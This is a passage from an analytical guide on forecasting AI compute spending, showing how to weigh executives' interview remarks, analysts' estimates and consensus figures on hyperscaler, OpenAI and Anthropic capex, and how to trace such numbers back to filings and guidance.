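Interview figures are also rounder. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at "probably $50, $60 billion", including $15–17 billion for land, power and the building. He knows these prices well, but he gave them while explaining why customers need Nvidia's help to build on that scale.

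On an earnings call, executives mainly address investors. An interview also reaches suppliers deciding whose orders to fill first, engineers deciding where to work, and governments deciding on permits and tariffs. A large spending figure can help the company with all of these groups. But in interviews executives also explain at length why the company is spending and what is holding it back, which they seldom do in guidance.

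### A procedure for reading an interview

1. Find the recording or a full transcript. Some podcasts publish their own, and broadcasters sometimes do too, as CNBC (2026) did for an August interview with Huang and several Wall Street executives. A summary is useful mainly for finding the original. For example, StationLM's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), a machine-made summary, is good enough to date a podcast to 31 October 2025 but not to quote from.
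2. Copy the exact words, including hedges such as "maybe" and "up to", and the question that prompted them.
3. Fix the unit and the period. The money may be capex, rent or all spending, for one company or an industry, in one country or worldwide. If the speaker left this open, record each possible reading.
4. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the remark. Remarks that embarrass the speaker's own company deserve more weight.
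5. Look for a matching filing or guidance statement. Disclosure law encourages executives of listed companies to repeat published figures, so the number may not be new. If the two disagree, use the filing.
6. Record a date on which someone can check the claim, and the source they should check it against.

### Zuckerberg's $600 billion

When Trump asked what Meta would spend over the next few years, Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know—at least $600 billion through '28 in the U.S." A live microphone then picked up his apology to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Particle.news' *Meta’s $600 Billion U.S. Pledge Clarified After White House Hot-Mic Moment* reports his later explanation that he had given the lower figure, which covered the years through 2028, and that Meta might invest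 more. On either account, he had more than one number to choose from and picked one on the spot.

He had reasons to choose a large one. Trump opened the evening by describing how his administration was helping the companies get electricity and permits. He also told reporters he would put a tariff on chips but spare companies building in the US.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, soon clarified that the $600 billion figure was the "total envelope" of planned US spending from 2025 through 2028, including hiring and operating costs, according to TheCFO's *Meta CFO clarifies Mark Zuckerberg’s $600bn AI investment*. An analyst estimated in MBI Deep Dives' *Notes and thoughts on Meta and Microsoft discussion at GS Communicopia* that about $350 billion of this would be running costs and about $250 billion capex.

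The figure still changed as others repeated it after the clarification. Meta formally announced the $600 billion in November 2025, with few specifics. Reuters' *Meta plans $600 billion US spend as AI data centers expand* (2025) gave the period as the next three years. In January, a Fortune article (2026) described AI infrastructure spending of "another $600 billion in the next two years".

| Version | What the money covers | Period | Average per year |
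|---|---|---|---|
| Li, September 2025 | All US spending, including running costs | 2025–2028 | $150bn |
| MBI Deep Dives, September 2025 | The capex part only | 2025–2028 | about $60bn |
| Reuters, November 2025 | US infrastructure and jobs | Three years | $200bn |
| Fortune, January 2026 | AI infrastructure | Two years | $300bn |

A forecaster who relied on the last version would have started from a capex figure about five times the analyst's estimate.

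The analyst's estimate then turned out to be much too low. Meta's capex for 2025 and its latest guidance for 2026 add up to about $212 billion worldwide, close to what the estimate allowed for the US over four years. If capex stays at the 2026 level, Meta will probably spend well over $600 billion in the US by the end of 2028, including running costs. Zuckerberg's "at least" was therefore accurate but of little use for forecasting capex. Once Li had explained what the total included, forecasters were better off setting it aside and working from Meta's guidance.

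Parts of the $600 billion total are easier to check. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* covers one campus, which will have 5 gigawatts of capacity. The $50 billion is about a twelfth of the total, but some of it may not be Meta's money, because outside investors own most of the company's joint venture in the state.

### Nadella's chips without power

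In October 2025, Nadella and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared together on the BG2 podcast. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, the host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Huang that there was no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years.

Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was power and the speed of construction. Without those, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that he couldn't plug in. He added, "In fact, that is my problem today." He lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. TechRadar dropped the "may" and reported that Microsoft had such chips. That changed the meaning only slightly, because Nadella had also said that the problem was real. But he didn't say how many chips there were, so a forecaster can't subtract them from an estimate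 of Microsoft's compute.

This is partly a statement against interest, since it implies that Microsoft had paid for chips that were earning nothing. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) called it a "stunning admission". But it also served Microsoft's interest, because Nadella was telling investors that there was no glut and blaming a shortage that governments and utilities could help to fix.

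Later evidence supported the part about buildings. Microsoft's leases signed but not yet begun more than tripled in the year to June 2026, as one would expect of a company short of space. In October 2026 it lowered its capex guidance because third parties had delivered capacity late.

Nadella also said that chip supply was not the problem, but that remark became outdated much faster. By April 2026, higher component prices were inflating Microsoft's guidance, and an analyst was asking whether the company could get enough components. A forecaster should therefore date any remark about constraints and check each quarter whether it still holds.

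Nadella's remark was a reason to change the expected delay between buying chips and using them, but not the spending forecast. For Microsoft in late 2025, it was safer to assume a delay of two quarters, the longer end of Epoch AI's range.

### OpenAI's changing totals

In an unofficial transcript of the same podcast, *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues*, Gerstner asks Altman how a company with $13 billion of revenue could pay for $1.4 trillion of computing. Fortune (2025) gave the full terms in November, reporting that OpenAI had signed "up to" $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years.

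In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, the planned total reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026). OpenAI gave a still higher figure, $856 billion, in a presentation it prepared that month for a computing deal (Stan, 2026).

| Date | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | up to $1.4tn | Eight years | $175bn |
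| February 2026 | about $600bn | To 2030 | $120bn |
| July 2026, press report | $750bn | To 2030 | $150bn |
| July 2026, presentation | about $856bn | 2026–2030 | $171bn |

The averages assume that every total "to 2030" covers the five years from 2026. On that basis, the February restatement cut the annual average by about 31%, although the total fell by 57%. By July, the average had almost returned to its original level. The presentation may even describe a faster build-up than the original commitments, because spending that grows over eight years averages less in the first five years than over all eight.

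Stan points out that the February figure was for compute and the July one for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the 43% increase between them may come from a broader definition.

The figures also suited their audiences. In February, OpenAI gave a lower total to investors who worried that it had promised more than it could pay. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment. The highest later figure appeared in material for a computing deal, where a large planned budget makes OpenAI a more attractive customer. Demand for AI also grew between February and July, so the change of audience may explain only part of the increase.

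Outsiders can check signed contracts more easily than plans. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts in November 2026, about half of the $1.4 trillion. That sum includes contracts that state only a maximum ("up to") amount. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and most of the contract value has no disclosed cancellation terms. Announced deals can also shrink before anyone signs them. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia had a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but took a $30 billion stake instead.

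About $550 billion of OpenAI's contracts are with Oracle and Microsoft, so adding its totals to hyperscaler capex would count many of the same chips twice.

### Amodei on the danger of buying too much

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to three years away. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute.

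Amodei answered that a developer has to reserve data centres a year or two before using them, so it has to guess its revenue that far ahead. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. He said the delay could be a year or two, or at a stretch five.

He gave the example of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) had been growing tenfold each year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion. He supposed that Anthropic had bought $1 trillion a year of compute to match, starting at the end of 2027.

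| What happens to revenue | Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against compute costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year | $1tn | None |
| Falls slightly short | $800bn | $200bn |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250bn | $750bn |
| Reaches $1tn a year late | $100bn | $900bn |

Amodei said that any of these shortfalls would bankrupt the company. Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute to serve strong growth, but not enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold. It accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

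Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's remarks as a warning that "even a slight miscalculation could sink the company". In the transcript, that warning applies only to buying $1 trillion of compute a year, which Anthropic had not done. Amodei said that "things would have to go pretty badly" for Anthropic's actual purchases to put it in financial trouble.

He was less clear about how much Anthropic was buying. He said it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", but a few minutes later he said its purchases were comparable to those of the biggest players. He also suggested that some competitors had not worked out the risks they were taking. He offered no evidence for this, and it made Anthropic look good the day after the company had announced a $30 billion funding round.

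Amodei's account of profit is more useful to a forecaster. In his simplified example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the developer makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, more compute goes to research and the profit disappears. If demand is higher, serving customers takes compute away from research and the profit grows. An unexpected profit therefore suggests the developer bought too little compute and may soon order more.

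He was willing to give figures for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Applying the procedure to this estimate gives the following record.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Podcast's own transcript, 13 February 2026 |
| Exact words | "probably, call it, 10-15 gigawatts" |
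| Unit and period | Capacity the whole industry builds in 2026. He didn't say whether this is power for the computers or for the whole site |
| What the speaker gains | An answer to the charge that he was buying too little for someone with his expectations |
| Matching filing | None covers the whole industry |
| Check | Early 2027, against estimates of capacity added in 2026 |

The later figures deserve much less weight than the first because they only apply the same tripling each year. If capacity doubled each year instead, the industry would build about 100 gigawatts in 2029, not 300.

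Amodei also said that each gigawatt cost "on the order of $10-15 billion a year", the estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite. Over the five years of compute in Amodei's example, that comes to $50–75 billion, close to Huang's $50–60 billion for building a gigawatt. Anyone who mistook the annual cost for the construction cost would expect a given budget to buy four or five times as much capacity as it could.

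### What Anthropic bought next

Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by 6 April, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Tenfold yearly growth would have brought it to about $18 billion by then, so revenue had already grown faster than the rate Amodei had declined to bet on.

Anthropic responded by signing deals for much more compute. In April it made agreements with Google and Broadcom, and separately with Amazon. It also rented capacity at Colossus, a data centre linked to Elon Musk's companies, under a contract worth up to $45 billion, though InterCapital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. One would expect a short exit clause from a buyer that needed capacity immediately but still feared being stuck with it.

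In November, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The company reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. At Amodei's cost per gigawatt, that $70.7 billion would pay for roughly five to seven gigawatts.

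A reader who concluded from the interview that Anthropic was a cautious buyer would have badly underestimated these purchases. The interview was much more useful for the rule behind that caution, which was to buy as much compute as the company could afford if growth slowed. Once revenue had tripled in about three months, the same rule allowed far larger purchases.

Amodei had also hinted at higher spending when Patel suggested that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. He declined to give exact figures but said that "these numbers are too small". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030. If that sum includes the $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027. The contracts signed so far are therefore only just consistent with his remark.

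The filing also shows that the risk he described is real. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The $70.7 billion due within a year is about one and a half times the $47 billion of annualized revenue that Particle.news reported when Anthropic first filed confidentially to go public, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its bills.

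Published totals of a company's commitments can vary even when it has made a filing. Within three weeks, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put them at up to $567 billion, AIStockWire's list at $671.5 billion, and the amended filing at $900.9 billion. Some of these totals leave out contracts that Anthropic can cancel, and others include obligations that are not for compute. The amount due within twelve months is the one to use for 2027, as with Alphabet's commitments.

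Capex would have been an even worse guide. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, when it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

### Do interviews reveal conviction before guidance does?

Long interviews are arguably worth taking seriously. Lawyers and finance staff prepare earnings guidance, and it usually covers only one year. A founder who talks freely for an hour may reveal how much the company is willing to spend on compute, months before the spending appears in a budget.

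Zuckerberg's interview on the Access podcast in September 2025 is the best support for this view. He said that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He said Meta would be "out of position" if superintelligence was possible in three years and it had built for five. About five weeks later, Meta warned investors of a larger increase in spending in 2026, and the midpoint of its January guidance was about 73% above its 2025 spending. Anyone who had raised their estimate after the podcast would have been right, although Zuckerberg had not said how much spending would rise or in which year.

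Altman's confidence also proved partly justified, since OpenAI's planned yearly spending returned almost to its original level after the February cut. But spending rose at every large AI company in this period, so almost any optimistic remark would have looked perceptive. Amodei's interview is a harder test because he urged restraint, and his company's commitments then grew enormously. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*, the host said he still found Amodei's caution inconsistent with Amodei's own predictions about AI. His guest, the analyst Dylan Patel, argued that the caution had forced Anthropic to use lower-quality suppliers.

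These cases suggest that an executive's confidence in an interview is weak evidence about the direction of spending and almost none about its size. OpenAI's yearly average fell by 31% in about three months and then rose by 43% in five. By comparison, the hyperscalers' first annual guidance missed actual spending by about 17% on average. When an executive states a total that covers years beyond any guidance, a reasonable starting range is half to double that figure. Such a total can justify widening the forecast range, but it should rarely change the central estimate.

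The reasons executives give deserve more weight because they help predict how a company will react to news. Zuckerberg and Amodei both worried about misjudging the arrival of powerful AI by a year or two, but drew opposite conclusions. Zuckerberg feared building too little, because Meta's advertising business can absorb a large loss. Anthropic had no comparable business, so Amodei feared buying too much. If AI revenue disappoints in 2027, a forecaster should therefore expect Anthropic to stop signing new contracts well before Meta cuts its capex. Meta has already kept spending despite negative free cash flow.

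## Weighing analysts' interviews and estimates

Outside analysts give figures that executives rarely do, such as how much the whole industry will spend or how many gigawatts it will add next year. Many of these figures start from the companies' own guidance, so a forecaster has to find out what the analyst added to it.

### Who makes the estimates

Investment-bank analysts forecast the accounts of the companies they follow, mainly for clients who trade the shares. Data firms such as LSEG, FactSet and Visible Alpha average these forecasts into a consensus. People who aren't clients often see only the headline figures. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025), from CreditSights, a research firm that serves bond investors, projected $602 billion of capex for five hyperscalers in 2026 and estimated that about 75% of it would go to AI. Non-clients have to request the full report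 with a business email address, so many people will quote the 75% without checking it.

Supply-chain research firms such as SemiAnalysis and TrendForce build their estimates up from components. TrendForce bases its forecast on server shipments and rack prices, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). SemiAnalysis works in enough detail to estimate how many silicon wafers a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems requires. These firms sell their data and models to investors and to companies in the industry. Interviews advertise that work, but listeners hear the results without seeing the model that produced them.

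Epoch AI, a non-profit, makes its data and methods freely available. It calculated its capex trend by fitting a constant growth rate to its quarterly figures. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it can't predict when the growth will stop.

Some commentators also own shares in companies that would benefit from the spending they forecast. In *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, Kindig (2026) argues that Wall Street's estimates are still too low, and discloses that she and her fund own shares in Nvidia and the memory maker Micron. Her record of past forecasts is useful because others can check it, but her outlook deserves the same caution as a chip executive's.

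### Two interviews with Dylan Patel

In March 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), that about 20 gigawatts of capacity would come online that year (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). In August, Dylan Patel gave 30 gigawatts for the same year (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). Forecasts of spending seemed to grow even faster, from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Most of the difference comes from what he was counting.

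| | March | August | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2026 | About 20 GW in America | 30 GW worldwide | Scope |
| Spending in 2026 | About $600bn by four companies, about $1tn across the supply chain | A little over $1tn | Scope, if compared with the $600bn |
| Spending in 2027 | – | About $2tn | A later year |
| Capacity added in 2027 and 2028 | – | 50 GW, then roughly 70 GW | Later years |
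| Anthropic at the end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | Above 5 GW | Little or none |
| OpenAI at the end of 2026 | Slightly more than Anthropic | Above 5 GW | Vaguer wording |
| Renting a gigawatt for a year | About $10bn | $10–15bn, but $25–40bn from SpaceX | New information |

Patel said in August that 70% of the world's new watts were going to America. That share of the 30 gigawatts worldwide is 21 gigawatts, almost exactly his March figure for America. A listener who wrote down both figures without noting which region each covered would have wrongly raised a forecast for 2026 by half.

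Patel's spending total for 2026 also hardly changed, although by Fitzgerald's count the four companies' combined guidance had risen to over $735 billion by July. Patel described his total as "on the order of a trillion dollars", which is too round a figure to show such an increase.

Dividing one of his figures by another can also mislead. In March, $1 trillion of spending and 20 gigawatts of capacity implied a cost of $50 billion a gigawatt. In August, slightly more spending and 30 gigawatts implied about $35 billion. That looks like a 30% drop in five months, but the March calculation probably divided worldwide spending by American capacity.

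In March, the host made a different mistake with units when he divided the $600 billion of capex by the yearly price of renting a gigawatt and got close to 50 gigawatts. Patel correctly explained that some of the money was for later years, including Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, but most of the overestimate came from using a yearly rent instead of the cost of building. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put that cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt, at which $600 billion would build 10–12 gigawatts.

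The August interview contained new information about prices. Patel said that SpaceX had rented computing capacity to Anthropic and Google at two to four times the usual rate, and that Anthropic had begun to make a profit. Because OpenAI and Anthropic could now earn more per gigawatt than other buyers could, he expected their share of newly added compute to rise from about 30% in 2026 to 40–50% in 2027. A forecaster could reasonably use this to revise an estimate of who gets the compute without changing the estimate of the 2026 world total.

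Patel's figures for 2028 need more care because he first put that year's capex at "more than $2 trillion" and later at $3–4 trillion. The first figure looks like a loose minimum, since he had also put 2027 "well north of $2 trillion". The second is more useful because he broke it down into over $2.5 trillion for computing equipment and another $1–2 trillion for data centres, energy and suppliers further down the chain. When the host rounded the roughly 70 gigawatts to 80, Patel called 80 the upper bound, so a forecast that uses 70 as its central estimate should allow more room below it than above.

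Some of the most striking numbers in the interview came from the host. He assumed that the two developers' capacity would keep tripling every year, and suggested that they would have 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028. Patel called this "a very aggressive goal" and doubted that other companies would sell them that much capacity. A forecaster who credits SemiAnalysis with the 100 gigawatts is misattributing the host's extrapolation.

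### Counting suppliers and buyers

Patel arrived at his $2 trillion estimate for 2027 by adding about $200 billion for chipmaking machines to larger sums for data centres, accelerators (AI chips) and energy. Such totals can count the same money more than once.

Suppose a hyperscaler pays Nvidia $10 billion for chips, Nvidia pays TSMC $2 billion to manufacture them, and TSMC spends $1 billion on new machines. The three payments add up to $13 billion, but the hyperscaler bought only $10 billion of chips, and that amount already includes Nvidia's payment to TSMC. An economist measuring investment could reasonably count $11 billion, since TSMC's machines are also long-lived assets. For an estimate of this year's spending on compute, the total is still $10 billion, because the machines will make chips in later years and TSMC will recover their cost through its prices.

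Patel did not give enough detail to show how much of his $2 trillion is counted twice. If "accelerators" means what buyers pay for them, the total is close to the economist's version. If he added chip suppliers' revenue to hyperscalers' capex, the total would be far too high. Either way, it isn't comparable with guidance from four companies.

Part of the $200 billion may have little to do with AI. Using SemiAnalysis's own model, the host estimated that the machines needed to raise yearly chip output by one gigawatt cost $3–4 billion. Raising output from 50 gigawatts a year to 70 would cost $60–80 billion. The rest presumably pays for replacements, growth after 2028, and factories that make chips for phones and cars.

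The $1 trillion figure for 2026 is easier to believe, because forecast spending by buyers alone comes close to it. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects $957 billion of capex in 2026 from nine cloud companies, five American and four Chinese. Spending by neoclouds and AI developers would add to that. So Patel could have reached $1 trillion without counting any suppliers, although he described the figure as covering the supply chain.

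The safest total for a compute forecast is what final buyers spend on the equipment. Suppliers' capex is better used separately, as evidence of how many chips they will be able to make in two or three years.

### How much compute the two developers will have at the end of 2026

Patel's forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be tested until the end of December 2026. So far, outsiders can check only his starting figure for OpenAI. He said the company began the year with 2 gigawatts, close to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed and Epoch AI also uses.

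The estimate of Anthropic's compute depends on what is included. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, running them on its own chips and sharing the revenue. Patel counts this capacity as Anthropic's, along with the capacity behind similar services at Google and Microsoft. Counting only what Anthropic rents gives a lower number, and both numbers can be right. The wider count is more useful for estimating how much computing serves Anthropic's customers, and the narrower one for estimating how much Anthropic could use to train a model.

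His August figures are also hard to reconcile. If each developer grew from about 2 gigawatts to just over 5, the two would add a little more than 6 together, which is about 20% of the 30 gigawatts added worldwide, not the 30% he gave. His share would be right if each finished the year at about 6.5 gigawatts, or if he meant 30% of the 21 gigawatts added in America. A forecaster can use 5 to 6.5 gigawatts as a range for each developer, but should not treat the share and the capacity as separate findings.

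Patel's forecast for Anthropic's growth has held up better than his argument for it. In March he assumed that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months, estimated that serving those customers would cost $40 billion, and divided that by $10 billion a gigawatt to get 4 more gigawatts. By August, he said, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 billion a year from each gigawatt that served customers. At that rate, $60 billion of revenue needs only 1.2 gigawatts. Anthropic may still pass 5 gigawatts, because its revenue has grown faster than he assumed and because he believes it is putting more of its compute into research. Even if it does, the forecast deserves less credit because its main premise has failed.

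Anthropic's November filing weakly supports Patel's figures. It lists $70.7 billion of obligations due in the twelve months from October 2026, enough to rent an average of five to seven gigawatts. If Anthropic had five gigawatts in December and took half of what Patel expects the two developers to gain in 2027, it would average about eight over those months and pay at least $80 billion. Amazon and Google could be paying for the additional capacity, Anthropic might not yet have signed some of the contracts, or Patel's figures could be somewhat high.

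### The record of consensus

Consensus capex forecasts for the hyperscalers have been much too low at the start of each of the past three years. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, Reuters) reports that LSEG's consensus for five companies' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) finds that consensus at the start of each of the two earlier years implied growth of roughly 20%, while actual growth exceeded 50% in both. The table converts those growth rates to dollars using Vanguard's yearly totals.

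| Year | Consensus at the start of the year | Outcome | Outcome above consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $185bn | $241bn | 30% |
| 2025 | About $289bn | $416bn | 44% |
| 2026 | $485bn | About $730bn (July consensus) | 51% so far |

Direct figures for 2025 agree with this reconstruction. S&P Global's *Assessing the Factors Driving Technology Investments* (2025) gives a January consensus of $274 billion for four companies, apparently for 2025. Kindig puts their actual spending at $410 billion, 50% more.

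January consensus was much less accurate than the guidance that companies published a few weeks later. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the consensus errors for 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.31, compared with 0.18 for Meta's and Alphabet's first guidance for those years.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because 2026 isn't over. As Bajarin (2026) points out in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, a research firm's review of old AI forecasts, a newer forecast shows that expectations have moved, but "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong". By October, though, the companies had spent so much of their budgets that the final total could not be anywhere near $485 billion.

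Forecasts made further ahead have missed by more. According to Kindig, analysts estimated in September 2024 that 2025 capex would be $253 billion, and the outcome was 62% higher. Their estimate for 2026 that same month was $284 billion, and guidance in August 2026 was 158% higher. The error for 2024 was about 25%, and she presents the increase as a sign that analysts are falling further behind. Part of the increase comes from the longer lead time, because the 2025 forecast was made four months before the year began and the 2026 forecast sixteen months before. In the table, where every forecast dates from about January, the errors grow much more slowly.

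Analysts tended to raise their capex estimates even before the boom. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) found that over the past decade analysts raised their first estimates of these companies' yearly capex by 33% on average, but have already raised those for fiscal 2027 by 183%.

Research firms that study the supply chain made similar mistakes. Lightwave reported early in 2024 that Dell'Oro, which tracks data-centre equipment, expected hyperscale cloud capex to grow by 17% that year. Bajarin found an August 2023 forecast that capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins AI chips to their memory, would reach 25,000–30,000 wafers a month in 2025. By January 2025, analysts expected more than 80,000 at the end of that year. Forecasts for broader markets were much more accurate. A January 2024 forecast of worldwide chip sales was only 2.3% too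 high for 2024, because weak sales of other chips offset the growth in AI chips.

So far, a simple trend line has been more accurate than the analyst consensus. Epoch AI projected $770 billion in spending by five companies in 2026 by extending the growth of about 70% a year since GPT-4's release. That is within about 2% of the later estimates of $755 billion and $777 billion. Epoch AI noted at the time that analysts and the companies expected slower growth. But the same method would have failed in 2023, when spending fell slightly after years of increases.

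Forecasters would do better to use this record to widen the upper half of their range for any year that companies have not yet guided on than to multiply each January's consensus by 1.4, the average miss over the three years. The errors come from one boom, so the multiplier would be badly wrong in the year the boom ends. It would also be out of date within weeks, because companies publish their first guidance in late January and February.

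### Why analysts stay close to guidance

Analysts revise their capex estimates mostly when companies report earnings, as Goldman Sachs's January and February figures show. The February figure comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, which cites the bank's analysts, and the January figure follows from the increase they gave.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the third-quarter results of 2025 | $465bn | |
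| December 2025, after those results | $527bn | +$62bn |
| January 2026, before the fourth-quarter results | $540bn | +$13bn |
| February 2026, after most of them | $667bn | +$127bn |

If both sets of figures cover the same companies, 94% of the increase came during the two earnings seasons. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, a note from the investment firm Coatue, Barton similarly describes bank analysts as "playing catch-up" after each company update. The pattern continued in July 2026, when analysts added over $125 billion to their 2027 forecasts during one earnings season, 张 reports in *美股这个财报季盈利增长“超预期”，科技巨头“资本开支与AI回报”双涨*.

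The main reason is probably that a company knows its own orders and an analyst doesn't. In February, Amazon guided to $200 billion when the consensus was about $147 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Kindig calculates that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together guided to $505 billion at the midpoint, when analysts had modelled $371 billion. After a surprise that large, an analyst would have needed a very good reason to keep the old estimate.

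Staying close to a company's guidance is also safer for the analyst. An analyst who forecasts $250 billion after the company has guided to $200 billion must defend the difference to clients, and will be alone in the error if spending falls short. If the guidance turns out to be wrong, an analyst who repeated it shares the error with the company and other analysts who did the same.

For periods without guidance, analysts have tended to assume that spending growth will slow, and they have repeatedly expected the slowdown too early. In late 2025, they expected growth to fall from 75% in the third quarter to 49% in the fourth and 25% by the end of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. Their assumption is sensible for most companies, since few can keep growing at 75%.

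Analysts who departed from consensus did somewhat better. In November 2025, CreditSights forecast $602 billion for 2026, well above the consensus of about $527 billion. But it still raised its estimate to about $750 billion after companies gave guidance, according to its *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*. From mid-February onwards, analysts mostly repeat what the companies have said in their totals for the current year.

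### Tracing a figure to its origin

The $600 billion in the March interview shows how one piece of evidence can look like several. Companies published their guidance in early February, and Fortune (2026) put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $630 billion. SemiAnalysis published a forecast of about $600 billion for the same four. In March the host read that forecast back to Patel, who repeated it and mentioned $180 billion for Google, the exact midpoint of Alphabet's guidance. Citing the guidance, SemiAnalysis and the podcast as separate sources would therefore probably count the same evidence three times.

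Analysts' estimates can also depend on hyperscalers' guidance indirectly, through forecasts for Nvidia. Goldman Sachs models worldwide AI capex from its own projections for Nvidia, assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment. Kindig gives the result for 2026 as $765 billion. This is close to the $755 billion expected from five hyperscalers, but it is weak confirmation of that figure because the two cover different spending and aren't independent. Goldman Sachs's figure covers AI spending by every buyer, while the hyperscaler figure covers all capex by five companies, including warehouses. In the week after the February guidance, analysts raised their estimates of Nvidia's revenue by about $90 billion. Goldman Sachs's projections date from 3 March, so they probably already reflected what the hyperscalers had said.

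Secondhand reports can also change what a figure means or get dates wrong. Reuters cautioned that its consensus covered all capex, because companies don't consistently disclose the AI part. On the same day, The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cited the analysis but called the $730 billion "AI capex". If CreditSights is right that about 75% goes to AI, the AI part is roughly $550 billion, and a reader of the second article would overestimate it by about a third. Goldman Sachs wrote that consensus had been too low in 2024 and 2025, but Longterm Wiki gives the years as 2025 and 2026.

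Searching for a round number makes the problem worse because it turns up separate figures that don't support one another. "$600 billion" has also been Mark Zuckerberg's figure for Meta's US spending through 2028, OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030, and CreditSights' estimate for five hyperscalers in 2026. Jensen Huang used it in August 2025 for yearly capex, but SiliconANGLE (2025) found that analysts and the companies were reporting almost $200 billion less.

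A forecaster can trace a figure back to a filing, an earnings call or a named dataset, noting at each step which companies, countries, year and kind of spending it covers, and who calculated it. Tracing the $730 billion figure leads from The Next Web to Reuters, then to LSEG, then to the bank analysts whose forecasts LSEG averages, and finally to the companies' guidance. If the search ends at a paywall or a remark in an interview, the figure is suitable only for a rough range.

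Two figures that come from the same guidance count as one piece of evidence. Server shipments, wafer orders and cash payments in filings can add independent evidence, because an analyst can learn about them without asking a hyperscaler what it plans to spend. Patel's remark about SpaceX's rental prices was evidence of this kind, and it was more informative to forecasters than his trillion-dollar totals.

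## Converting dollars into computing capacity

A forecaster who has settled on a figure for a company's capex can convert it into computing capacity with one formula:

capacity added = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100-equivalent

An AI server is a complete machine that includes AI chips, memory and networking. The formula gives the capacity a company buys in a year. Some of that capacity won't start running until the following year, so the forecaster shifts the result by the delay between buying a server and switching it on.

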